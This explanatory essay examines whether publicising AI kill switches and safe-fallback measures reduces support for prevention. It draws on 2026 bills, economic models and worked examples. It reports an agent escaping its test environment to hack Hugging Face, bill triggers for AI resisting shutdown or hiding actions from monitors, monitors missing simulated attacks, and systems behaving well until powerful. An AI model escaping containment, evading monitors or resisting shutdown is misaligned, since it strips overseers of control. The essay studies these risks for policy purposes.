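# Does publicising emergency shutdown and fallback measures for AI weaken support for prevention?

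## What are shutdown and fallback measures, and how do they differ from prevention?

A fallback measure is anything a company or government prepares in advance to stop or limit harm after an AI system misbehaves. Emergency shutdown is the best-known kind, and temporarily switching to a weaker, safer model is another. Prevention is anything that makes a dangerous failure less likely to start, such as safety standards, testing before release, alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and slowing or pausing development.

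AI safety can include both prevention and fallback measures, just as a building can have both sound wiring and a sprinkler system. But money and political attention are limited, and some people fear that a public that hears a lot about the off switch will push less hard for safer systems. Others expect the opposite, because talk of an emergency stop suggests there may be an emergency. The question became practical in 2026, when a series of incidents led lawmakers in Washington and California to propose a "kill switch", the popular and legislative name for a technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system.

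### What it means to shut down an AI system

Many copies of a large AI model run at once on chips in data centres, and customers reach them over the internet, often through products that other companies have built on the model. No single switch turns all of this off, so "shut it down" can mean many different things. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts the options by the level at which somebody intervenes, from the chips and buildings up to the software and network links through which a system acts. Each level has its own "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, which may not be the developer.

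Each level also allows narrow or broad action. On the network, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In the data centre, the operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole site. The right choice depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, it may be enough to filter addresses or restrict access to the interface through which customers' software sends requests. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that has left its contained environment without anyone noticing may call for several broader measures at once, and for coordination among those who control them. Broader action also causes more disruption for people who had nothing to do with the incident.

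Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, and the guide uses them as its model. The comparison makes stopping an AI incident look a little easier than it is. A plant's safety system halts the process when instruments detect a hazard that engineers identified beforehand. An official who wants to stop an AI incident has to find its source, identify the least disruptive action that would end it, find out who controls that action and how to reach them, and then work out how to check that it worked.

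Some services cannot simply stop. If a hospital uses a model to check drug doses, or a bank uses one to catch card fraud, switching the model off also removes that protection. The proposed answer is "safe fallback", in which the provider moves its customers to a weaker model that people have better reason to trust, or to a procedure without AI, and brings the stronger model back once engineers have found and fixed the fault. This is similar to a hospital switching to its backup generator, except that here the operator would cause the outage on purpose.

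Fallback takes preparation. Somebody has to test the substitute on the actual task and keep enough computing power free to run it. The switch has to happen within the longest interruption the service can tolerate, which may be seconds for a vehicle and a day for a homework tutor. The older model may also share the newer one's fault, in which case switching achieves little. If the last model that people trust is several generations old, falling back to it could be nearly as disruptive as having no model. Where safe fallback works, it makes shutdown much less disruptive, so an operator who would hesitate to cut off a hospital might act sooner.

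### One incident from cause to damage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in an internal evaluation that prompts models to attack computer systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reported that the system got out of its controlled environment, found vulnerabilities and used them to hack Hugging Face. Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) said the hack "compromised the infrastructure" of Hugging Face.

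Prevention belongs at the start of that chain. OpenAI could have trained a model less inclined to leave the bounds of an exercise, strengthened the test's containment, asked outsiders to check that containment, or postponed the test until it had done so. Fallback measures begin after the agent has escaped. Staff halt the run and cut the agent's connection, and Hugging Face blocks the traffic. The value of these measures depends on speed, because a halt after the break-in can only limit further harm.

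The line between prevention and fallback is less clear than the definitions imply. The walls around the test are prevention if the failure is the agent's escape, which is the more natural reading because nobody outside is in danger until the agent gets out. But someone who counts the agent's first attempt to leave as the failure could reasonably call the walls a fallback. Monitoring can serve as both prevention and fallback. A person or another AI system watching the agent's actions may catch it probing the walls and end the run in time. If that fails, responders can use the same records to see what to shut off. Incident reports come after the harm but help prevent the next case.

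A shutdown can be prevention if it comes early enough, because shutdown and fallback measures differ from prevention more in timing than in the tools used. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the US Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because their hacking abilities were so advanced. By that account, officials acted on what the models could do, before any disaster.

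### What governments have done so far

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would apply to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offer that system to others, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

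Such a company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from producing output, to end or suspend users' access, and to shut the system down entirely. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security after learning of one. Four kinds of event count:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
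- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill terms a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second of these requires that anyone has come to harm.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to take measures in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger a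 kill switch, what it would shut off and when. The House text partly addresses this by naming the official and listing the triggers.

The graduated response is less binding than the sponsors' summary suggests. The department would have to *consider* requiring a range of measures for cases of credible risk: slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these is safe fallback, and nothing in the bill makes it compulsory. The power to give orders begins only when the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", so it would not be enough for a model to be dangerous.

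The bill also probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu's office presents it as a response to that breach. It covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), and only if the company is offering the system to others. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, this breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer might argue that the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, and that an agent loose inside another company's servers has left that environment, but the model would still be unreleased. The department could perhaps close this gap, since the bill would require it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

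The Act does not require testing before release or set a safety standard for training. It is almost purely a fallback law, so it is a useful case for examining whether fallbacks displace prevention. Lieu is separately drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. At the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, the Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, newly elected as House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

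The Senate's version is the AI Emergency Button Act, introduced by John Kennedy, a Republican. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected on 16 September, and Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, described this as another failed attempt by Congress to advance AI legislation. Bills aimed more at prevention were doing no better. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, according to senators, Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill were all stalled.

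California has gone furthest in combining shutdown measures with prevention. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill combined a shutdown capability with safety protocols before training and risk assessments before release. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several possible changes to the law. These included a kill switch for frontier models (the most advanced ones), with independent organisations continually checking that it works, as well as audits by outside experts based inside the laboratories and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. The order itself did not require anyone to build a kill switch.

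*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations released on 18 November, including a proposed power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The other recommendations include mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these measures binds developers yet, because they are only recommendations and the order that commissioned them refers to amending state law.

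The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*.

Developers can build such systems without waiting for a law. But in July 2026, as Lieu's office noted, nothing required the makers of the most powerful models to remain able to intervene when a system misbehaves.

### Moral hazard and related terms

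People who worry that fallbacks undermine prevention usually call the problem moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where it refers specifically to insured people taking less care because the insurer will pay for their losses and cannot monitor them closely enough to charge for carelessness. For example, a homeowner with fire insurance might stop replacing the batteries in the smoke alarm.

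Unlike an insured person, a voter who hears about a kill switch has no promise that anyone will cover their losses, and may well be among the people hurt if an AI system does run out of control. A working switch also makes the loss smaller, whereas insurance only moves it to somebody else. Moral hazard in the insurer's sense fits developers better, because much of the damage from a serious failure would land on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, and regulators see little of the care taken inside a laboratory. But that is true with or without an off switch. The switch adds to the moral hazard only if it shifts more of the cost away from the developer, for instance because a government takes over stopping runaway systems and the developer then spends less on controlling them.

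The moral hazard hypothesis about AI is therefore broader than the insurance term it is named after. The hypothesis is that knowing of a fallback measure, or having one, reduces prevention, for whatever reason. One possible reason is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel better protected, like a driver who speeds up after fastening the seat belt. This involves no insurer, and it can happen even if the protection isn't real, as long as the driver believes in it.

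A little arithmetic shows why the size of the effect matters as well as its direction. The expected harm from a failure is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do:

expected harm = *p* × *L*

Prevention lowers the probability of a failure, and a fallback lowers the damage if one happens. In an invented example, a 2% chance of a failure that would do 100 units of damage gives an expected harm of 2. An off switch that limits the damage to 40 units reduces the expected harm to 0.8. If the developer then becomes less careful and the probability rises to 3%, the expected harm rises to 1.2, which is still lower than without the switch. The benefit disappears only when the probability reaches 5%. A fallback could therefore still be worth having even if a study found that fallbacks make people somewhat less careful.

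Economists call it a substitution effect, or crowding out, when more of the fallback leads to less prevention. Risk compensation can cause this, and so can a legislature having time for only one AI bill. The opposite is complementarity, where more of the fallback leads to more prevention. This can happen through the alarm effect, in which news of a drastic fallback makes the danger seem more serious and so raises support for prevention. It can also happen through administration, because inspectors hired to check shutdown systems would learn a lot about how companies train and test their models. Reassurance and alarm can affect the same person at the same time, and a survey that records only that person's final opinion will measure just the net effect.

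### Publicising a measure, deploying it, and what might change

A government or company can publicise a fallback without deploying it. The American bills are roughly at that stage, since millions of people may have read about an AI kill switch but no federal kill switch law is in force. A company can also install a halt system that nobody outside hears about. The public can react only to what it hears, but a developer's engineers know what they have and may change how they work because of it, even if it is never publicised. An experiment in which people read an article about shutdown plans therefore tests the effect of publicity, and we cannot assume its result applies to a laboratory that has installed a shutdown system. The worst combination would be a well-publicised switch that does not work, since people might relax without gaining any protection.

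It matters just as much whose behaviour is supposed to change. Public support for prevention means how strongly people back preventive policies, as shown by their stated opinions, votes, donations or other acts. Developers' conduct is a separate outcome, shown by how long they test a model, how much they spend on safety and whether they delay a release. Government rules, meaning what the law requires, are a third.

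Public opinion and law can diverge, as they did in 2026. In a poll that Lieu's office cited, 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, yet one senator's objection stopped Kennedy's bill. It is also hard to infer cause and effect from the rules themselves. California's November package contains both shutdown powers and preventive standards, which is consistent with the two being complementary. But Newsom's office justified the whole package by citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments, and those incidents might have led to the preventive standards even if nobody had ever mentioned a kill switch.

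## Why might hearing about a shutdown plan lower support for prevention, or raise it?

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) introduced the terms economists still use for two ways to deal with a possible loss. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as a better lock does for burglary. Self-insurance, which needs no insurer, makes a loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does for a fire. In these terms, testing an AI model before release is self-protection and a kill switch is self-insurance.

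Ehrlich and Becker also looked at ordinary insurance, the kind a company sells. According to Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, they found that it is a substitute for self-insurance but could, surprisingly, be a complement to self-protection. Moral hazard would lead us to expect insured people to take less care. But if the insurer can see how careful its customers are and charges the careful ones less, buying a policy gives them an extra reason to fit the better lock.

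A shutdown plan has no insurance premium that could be lowered to reward care, so if it encourages prevention, it must do so in some other way. Countries are often in a similar position because no company will insure them against many of the disasters they fear. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the distinction to countries, including those that cannot buy insurance, and reports a tendency towards misallocation.

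### A worked example

Imagine one decision-maker who pays for prevention and also suffers the harm if prevention fails. Call the spending on prevention *x*, measured in the same units as the damage, and suppose that the probability of a serious incident is

*p*(*x*) = 0.10 × e^(−*x*)

With no prevention the probability is 10%, and each further unit of spending removes about 63% of whatever risk is left. An incident does 100 units of damage. The decision-maker wants the lowest total of spending and expected harm:

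total cost = *x* + 100 × 0.10 × e^(−*x*) = *x* + 10e^(−*x*)

The sum of spending and expected harm is lowest when the last unit spent reduces expected harm by exactly one unit. This happens when 10e^(−*x*) = 1, so *x* = ln 10, or about 2.30. The risk of an incident is then 1%, expected harm is 1, and the sum is 3.30.

Now somebody announces a shutdown system, and the decision-maker believes it would halve the damage. Avoiding an incident now saves 50 units instead of 100, so prevention is worth less. The sum of spending and expected harm is lowest when 5e^(−*x*) = 1, so spending falls to 1.61 and the risk of an incident doubles to 2%. Expected harm is 2% of 50, or 1, the same as without the shutdown system, so the whole benefit of the fallback goes into lower spending on prevention.

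This is rational, and it does no damage as long as the belief is true. But suppose the fallback prevents only 10% of the damage on average, perhaps because it halves the damage when used in time, but operators manage that in only one incident out of five. The risk is still 2%, because the decision-maker set the spending based on the belief, but the harm per incident is now 90, so expected harm rises to 1.8.

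| Situation | Spending on prevention | Risk of an incident | Damage per incident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 2.30 | 1.0% | 100 | 1.0 | 3.30 |
| Fallback halves the damage, as believed | 1.61 | 2.0% | 50 | 1.0 | 2.61 |
| Fallback saves 10%, but the decision-maker believes it saves half | 1.61 | 2.0% | 90 | 1.8 | 3.41 |
| Fallback saves 10%, and the decision-maker knows it | 2.20 | 1.1% | 90 | 1.0 | 3.20 |

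The totals leave out the cost of building the fallback. The bottom two rows have the same weak fallback, and differ only because of the mistaken belief. Even the mistaken decision-maker would be better off overall if the true saving were above about 15%, because the money saved on prevention would outweigh the extra harm. People who bear the harm and get none of the savings would still be worse off.

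Expected harm returns to exactly 1 in this example only because of the curve chosen for the probability. If the probability were 0.10/(1 + *x*) instead, halving the damage would raise the risk of an incident from 3.2% to 4.5%, but expected harm would fall from 3.16 to 2.24. Prevention declines in any version of this simple set-up, because there is less reason to prevent a smaller loss. How much of the fallback's benefit this decline cancels depends on how quickly extra prevention becomes less effective, and nobody has measured that for AI.

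Voters don't choose the level of prevention, *x*, but we can treat their support for prevention as the level they would like somebody to provide. A voter who hears that a kill switch would limit the damage then has a sensible reason to want less prevention, but will want too little if the account exaggerates how much the switch would help.

### When a shutdown system makes prevention more valuable

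Unlike the switch considered so far, an AI shutdown switch probably works less well if its owner has been careless. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes the emergency response that OpenAI rebuilt after the Hugging Face breach. An AI monitor reads the chain of thought of OpenAI's agents (the reasoning they write out as they work) and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure works only if the monitor notices the problem and the agent's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Research that makes models' written reasoning more accurate is a form of prevention, and it would also make the shutdown procedure work better.

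Staff can't stop an agent they haven't noticed, and monitors still miss a lot. Scribner also reported a test in which Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times. Half got through every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight.

To put this into the example, let *q*(*x*) be the chance that the fallback works, and suppose for simplicity that it prevents all the damage when it does. Expected harm becomes

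100 × *p*(*x*) × (1 − *q*(*x*))

An extra bit of prevention now does two things. It makes incidents rarer, although this is worth less than it used to be, because the fallback would have caught some of those incidents anyway. It also makes the fallback more likely to work in the incidents that remain. Writing *p*′ and *q*′ for the rates at which *p* and *q* change as spending rises, the benefit of a little more prevention is

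with the fallback: 100 × [−*p*′(*x*) × (1 − *q*(*x*)) + *p*(*x*) × *q*′(*x*)]

without it: 100 × [−*p*′(*x*)]

The fallback therefore raises the value of prevention when *p*(*x*) × *q*′(*x*) is greater than −*p*′(*x*) × *q*(*x*). With this example's probability curve, −*p*′ is equal to *p*, so the two cancel and leave a short condition for complementarity:

*q*′(*x*) > *q*(*x*)

For the decision-maker who was spending 2.30 before the switch was available, having the switch is a reason to spend more if it works 20% of the time and another 0.1 of spending on prevention would raise that to more than 22%. If the switch already works 80% of the time, the same 0.1 would have to raise that to more than 88%. The condition gets harder to meet as the switch improves. Because no switch works more than 100% of the time, the condition could hold for at most another 1.61 units of spending, starting from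 20%.

Shutdown and prevention are most likely to be complements when shutdown is unreliable and depends heavily on good monitoring and testing, which seems to describe AI in 2026. A highly reliable shutdown switch would make them more likely to be substitutes.

The effect also depends on the kind of prevention, which a single *x* does not distinguish. Better monitoring improves the switch directly, as does training a model not to resist being stopped. Postponing a model's release does little for the switch unless engineers use the extra time to work on it. A company or government could therefore reasonably respond to a new shutdown system by wanting more monitoring and less delay. A study that measured only support for "AI safety" in general would average these opposite changes and might find no effect.

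This reasoning applies to people who know that the switch depends on the monitoring. Someone who thinks the switch would work regardless will think of *q* as fixed, so the simpler example applies to them.

### How the news could lower support

Hardly anyone in the 2026 debate seems to have made the moral hazard claim outright, that AI kill switches make the public complacent. Critics of kill switches mostly had other objections, which don't depend on that claim. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity publication, called the idea a backdoor, a deliberately built way into a system. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen wrote in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill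 switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that a kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new risks for critical infrastructure.

The closest published argument to the moral hazard claim is in an older Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, which says that AI development should stop and that safety research helps it continue. The moral hazard claim is roughly the same argument applied to shutdown plans.

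The argument that publicising kill switches weakens support for prevention therefore has to combine several separate ideas about how people respond to such news. The simplest, reassurance, is that people expect less damage and worry less when they hear that someone can stop a dangerous system. President Trump offered this kind of reassurance in September 2026, when he said that we "always have something to stop them" and imagined getting rid of an unwanted robot with "a little gear". Scribner, who reported the remark, pointed out that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A voter who took Trump at his word would be in the third row of the table.

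Three days after Scribner's article, Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reported that Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen. His faith in the off switch may have made him relaxed about slowing down, or he may just as easily have opposed a slowdown for other reasons and found the off switch a handy argument. He had liked the idea for months. When asked in April whether the government should have some safeguard such as a kill switch, he replied "There should be", according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). Either way, the effect on listeners could be the same, because a politician who already dislikes prevention can still point to the switch, and supporters may relax as a result.

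Faith in a technical fix is slightly different from reassurance. Someone can remain quite frightened of AI but decide that it is a job for engineers, and so see no point in writing to a senator about it. The phrase "kill switch" encourages this view because it suggests a device that somebody could simply build, like the ones in factories. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that for AI the switch was "more of an aspiration than a reality". Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the metaphor itself reductive.

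One problem is that the same name covers both easy and very hard tasks. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial, because you can unplug a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible. Companies already sell the local version. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets a business halt a single request, one agent or its whole account by blocking the credentials that its agents need. That's useful for a firm whose customer-service agent is misbehaving, but a reader who sees the advertisement and a headline about rogue superintelligence in the same week could easily think that the product solves the problem in the headline.

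The more ambitious fixes still require political agreement. Nitzberg suggested that each data-centre chip could require a regular signal from the authorities and stop working when the signal stopped. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed something similar, with chips that need a valid licence to run. Scribner noted that the think tank thought existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all the most advanced ones had the mechanism. Slowing AI development would require much the same kind of agreement, so avoiding diplomacy is not a reason to prefer the chips.

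People may also care less about the device than about who is in charge of it. A published shutdown plan suggests that competent officials have thought about the problem, which can make public pressure seem unnecessary. Trump expressed an extreme version of this view in September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and attributed efforts to limit the technology to a conspiracy.

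There are good reasons to doubt that whoever holds the switch will use it. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one would be easy, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and hurts the operator's competitive position. Nitzberg worried that the people responsible might have to decide before they had all the information. These problems are the main reason a switch that works perfectly in a drill might prevent only 10% of the damage in practice. Trust also varies a great deal between listeners. Someone who sees a government kill switch as a backdoor will not be reassured by news of one, but may not support safety standards more strongly either, since the same government would write them.

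The remaining worry is that a shutdown plan could draw political attention away from prevention, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. A proposal with a vivid name can take up a lot of Congress's time. Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, said that policymakers should focus on mandatory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He thought that AI systems were not yet at the point of seizing computers and resisting shutdown. Bambauer and Nguyen wanted regulation to concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. All three objected that lawmakers were working on the wrong thing, not that voters would become complacent.

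But a kill switch bill displaces a better bill only if the better bill had a chance of passing. Senator John Kennedy, whose own bill failed in September, complained that Congress was too lazy to pass a broader law, according to The News International. If he was right, the kill switch bill took nothing away from prevention, though he had an obvious interest in saying this. The newspaper also reported that senators were still negotiating a "duty of care" bill, which would oblige developers to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities seek court orders against dangerous models. The kill switch bills could displace that bill, but there's no sign that they have slowed it down.

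Lawmakers can also put both kinds of measure into one bill. Giella described the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced in the House. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant or revoke their access. Revoking an agent's access is a fallback and verifying its builder is closer to prevention, so a single vote on the bill would cover both.

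### How the news could raise support

A headline about a kill switch bill may alarm someone who has never thought about AI running out of control, because they learn that members of Congress take the possibility seriously.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much alarm it would take to outweigh the reassurance. The amount of prevention the decision-maker wants depends on the product of two estimates, the probability of an incident without any prevention and the damage it would do. Suppose that news of a kill switch persuades someone that the damage would be 50 rather than 100, but also that the probability is 20% rather than 10%. The product is still 10, so they want as much prevention as before, 2.30. If the news instead raises their estimate of the probability to 30%, they want 2.71, and if it leaves the estimate at 10%, they want only 1.61. In a survey asking how much prevention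 people want, the person who settled on 20% would give the same answer as someone who had never heard the news.

The effect probably depends on what people hear about the switch. A plan to unplug a cable sounds routine, but Vermeer has also explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system, which seems very unlikely to calm anyone. Someone who learns that governments want a kill switch, but that Hinton, a leading expert, expects it to fail, is alarmed without being reassured. If that person now puts the starting probability at 20% and still expects 100 units of damage, the amount of prevention they want rises from 2.30 to 3.00. Arguing that the switch won't work may therefore do more for prevention than warning that it will make people complacent.

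The events of 2026 fit the alarm effect but don't establish it, because the alarm mostly came before the kill switches. In DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the "wake-up call" is the escaped OpenAI agent, and the calls for a switch are a response to it. Fear and demands to slow down also came first in September, as Hall described. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over existential risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress at the weekend, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly supported him. By the Monday, another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, was raising the idea of mandatory kill switches. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll from that month in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. The public had heard a good deal about kill switches by then, so the idea clearly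 hadn't reassured everyone, but the poll doesn't show whether support for a pause would have been higher or lower if people hadn't heard about them.

It may matter more that the same people were asking for both prevention and fallback measures. Amodei and Clark, from the same company, publicised a slowdown and a kill switch within days of each other. Altman said that competition should not excuse recklessness and, according to The News International, that OpenAI was developing automatic shut-off systems. Someone following the news that week would have heard about the fallback alongside prevention, and so had less reason to think of it as a replacement.

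A kill switch law could also help prevention because it would be the first law of its kind. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, called the AI Kill Switch Act "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of The Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella he hoped the new Democratic majority in Congress would advance the Act together with the AI Incident Reporting Act. That bill, which Nathaniel Moran introduced separately, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents both bills as part of the same demand that AI companies slow down their race.

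A shutdown law might lead to a testing law, because it would force officials to decide what counts as too dangerous. Ted Lieu complained in an article that when officials acted against Anthropic's models, they had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown that people would feel around the world. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. Once officials had set a threshold, Congress could require testing for any model that came close to it, without restarting the argument from scratch. This could change what governments require even if public opinion stayed the same.

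Not all supporters of the bill expect it to lead in this direction. In the announcement that carried Leahy's endorsement, Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He said developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and enter higher-stakes markets, making the bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate". This is close to risk compensation, except that Beall offered it as a selling point. Shipping faster needn't mean testing less, because a company could also ship faster if fewer of its customers were nervous. Whether developers would take more risk is also a separate question from what voters think. But voters persuaded by Beall's argument would see a good brake as a reason not to slow down, and should therefore become less keen on a pause.

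Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, used the driving comparison differently in the same announcement. He said developers should never deploy advanced models without a reliable off switch. Under a strict version of that rule, a company couldn't release a model unless it could show that its switch worked. The shutdown requirement would then be a form of prevention, and it would block more releases if reliable switches proved harder to build.

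A shutdown plan might also lower support for prevention if people are satisfied with a first reform and stop campaigning. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, recall that socialists argued over whether social democratic reforms would pacify the working class, and that civil rights activists faced a similar choice between incremental and revolutionary change. Opponents of animal farming still disagree about welfare reforms, which improve animals' lives but may also make the practice seem more acceptable. Sterri and Skjelbred leave these questions open. For AI, the answer could depend on whether groups like ControlAI keep their members and donors after a kill switch bill passes.

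### Fewer accidents for the public to see

A working shutdown system could also affect public opinion even if nobody hears about it, by stopping incidents before they become news.

Sterri and Skjelbred examine a version of this argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The argument is that people are unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI research unless they can see AI doing harm, as they do when accidents happen. Safety work makes accidents rarer and milder, so the public grows complacent and a ban becomes less likely. If humanity needs a ban to survive, safety work could increase the danger. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban.

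Their argument is about preventing accidents, and it needs some adjustment for shutdown. A shutdown cuts short an accident that prevention would have avoided entirely, so there is still an event to tell people about. Politicians can also act without a catastrophe. The breach at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it led to the AI Kill Switch Act. The News International quoted a commentator who called the period a "mini-Chernobyl", meaning a string of unsettling incidents that finally got Washington's attention.

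Still, a better shutdown system could have prevented even that much attention. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then halted the run in time, there would have been no break-in, and OpenAI might not have disclosed that an agent had misbehaved inside its own test. Lieu and Moran might then have had no bill to announce that week. That would have been a better outcome in July, but the public would have known less about what these systems can do. Safe fallback could hide even more, because a customer whose provider quietly switches to an older model may notice only slightly worse answers.

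Sterri and Skjelbred accept that the argument is intuitively appealing but reject the strategy. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. The strategy also has practical problems. If an AI system kills a small number of people, those who profit from AI can call it a technical glitch that they will fix. A near-existential accident might come too late for anyone to rein the technology in. Nobody can arrange for an accident to be frightening enough to bring about a ban without doing irreparable damage. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to, which would leave no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would find it hard to use it convincingly afterwards.

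Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build a movement on anger about job losses from automation, which they think are harder to dismiss as a glitch. They admit their own plan is ethically dubious too.

The ethical objection is even stronger for shutdown. Declining to fund some safety research makes a future accident more likely, but leaving a rogue agent running so that voters will notice it means watching people come to harm when you could stop it. It would also be an odd way to inform the public, since a company could stop the agent and publish what happened. Moran's reporting bill would partly provide for such disclosure. It covers dangerous capabilities and safety incidents as well as breaches, and would have the Commerce Department notify Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours. Lawmakers could then still learn of a halted run like the one imagined above, although a report to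 a government department is much less visible to the public than front-page news.

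## Would AI developers take more risk if they had a fallback?

A shutdown system might lead developers to build more powerful models, or release them sooner, because a mistake would do less damage. Almost all the research on this concerns safety work in general, meaning anything that makes an AI system of a given capability less dangerous. Most of it is theoretical, and only some of it applies to shutdown systems.

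### One developer with no rivals

The simplest model comes from an online essay and has a single AI developer. Other people do an amount of safety work, *S*, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. A system with *C* = 0 is the most capable one that poses no risk. Anything above that either kills everyone or turns out to be safe, and the probability that everyone survives is

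*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it. A catastrophe gives the developer a payoff of zero. Survival gives it *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without the system would be than the catastrophe. The developer wants the highest expected payoff:

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A little more capability raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

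*C* = *S* − *k*

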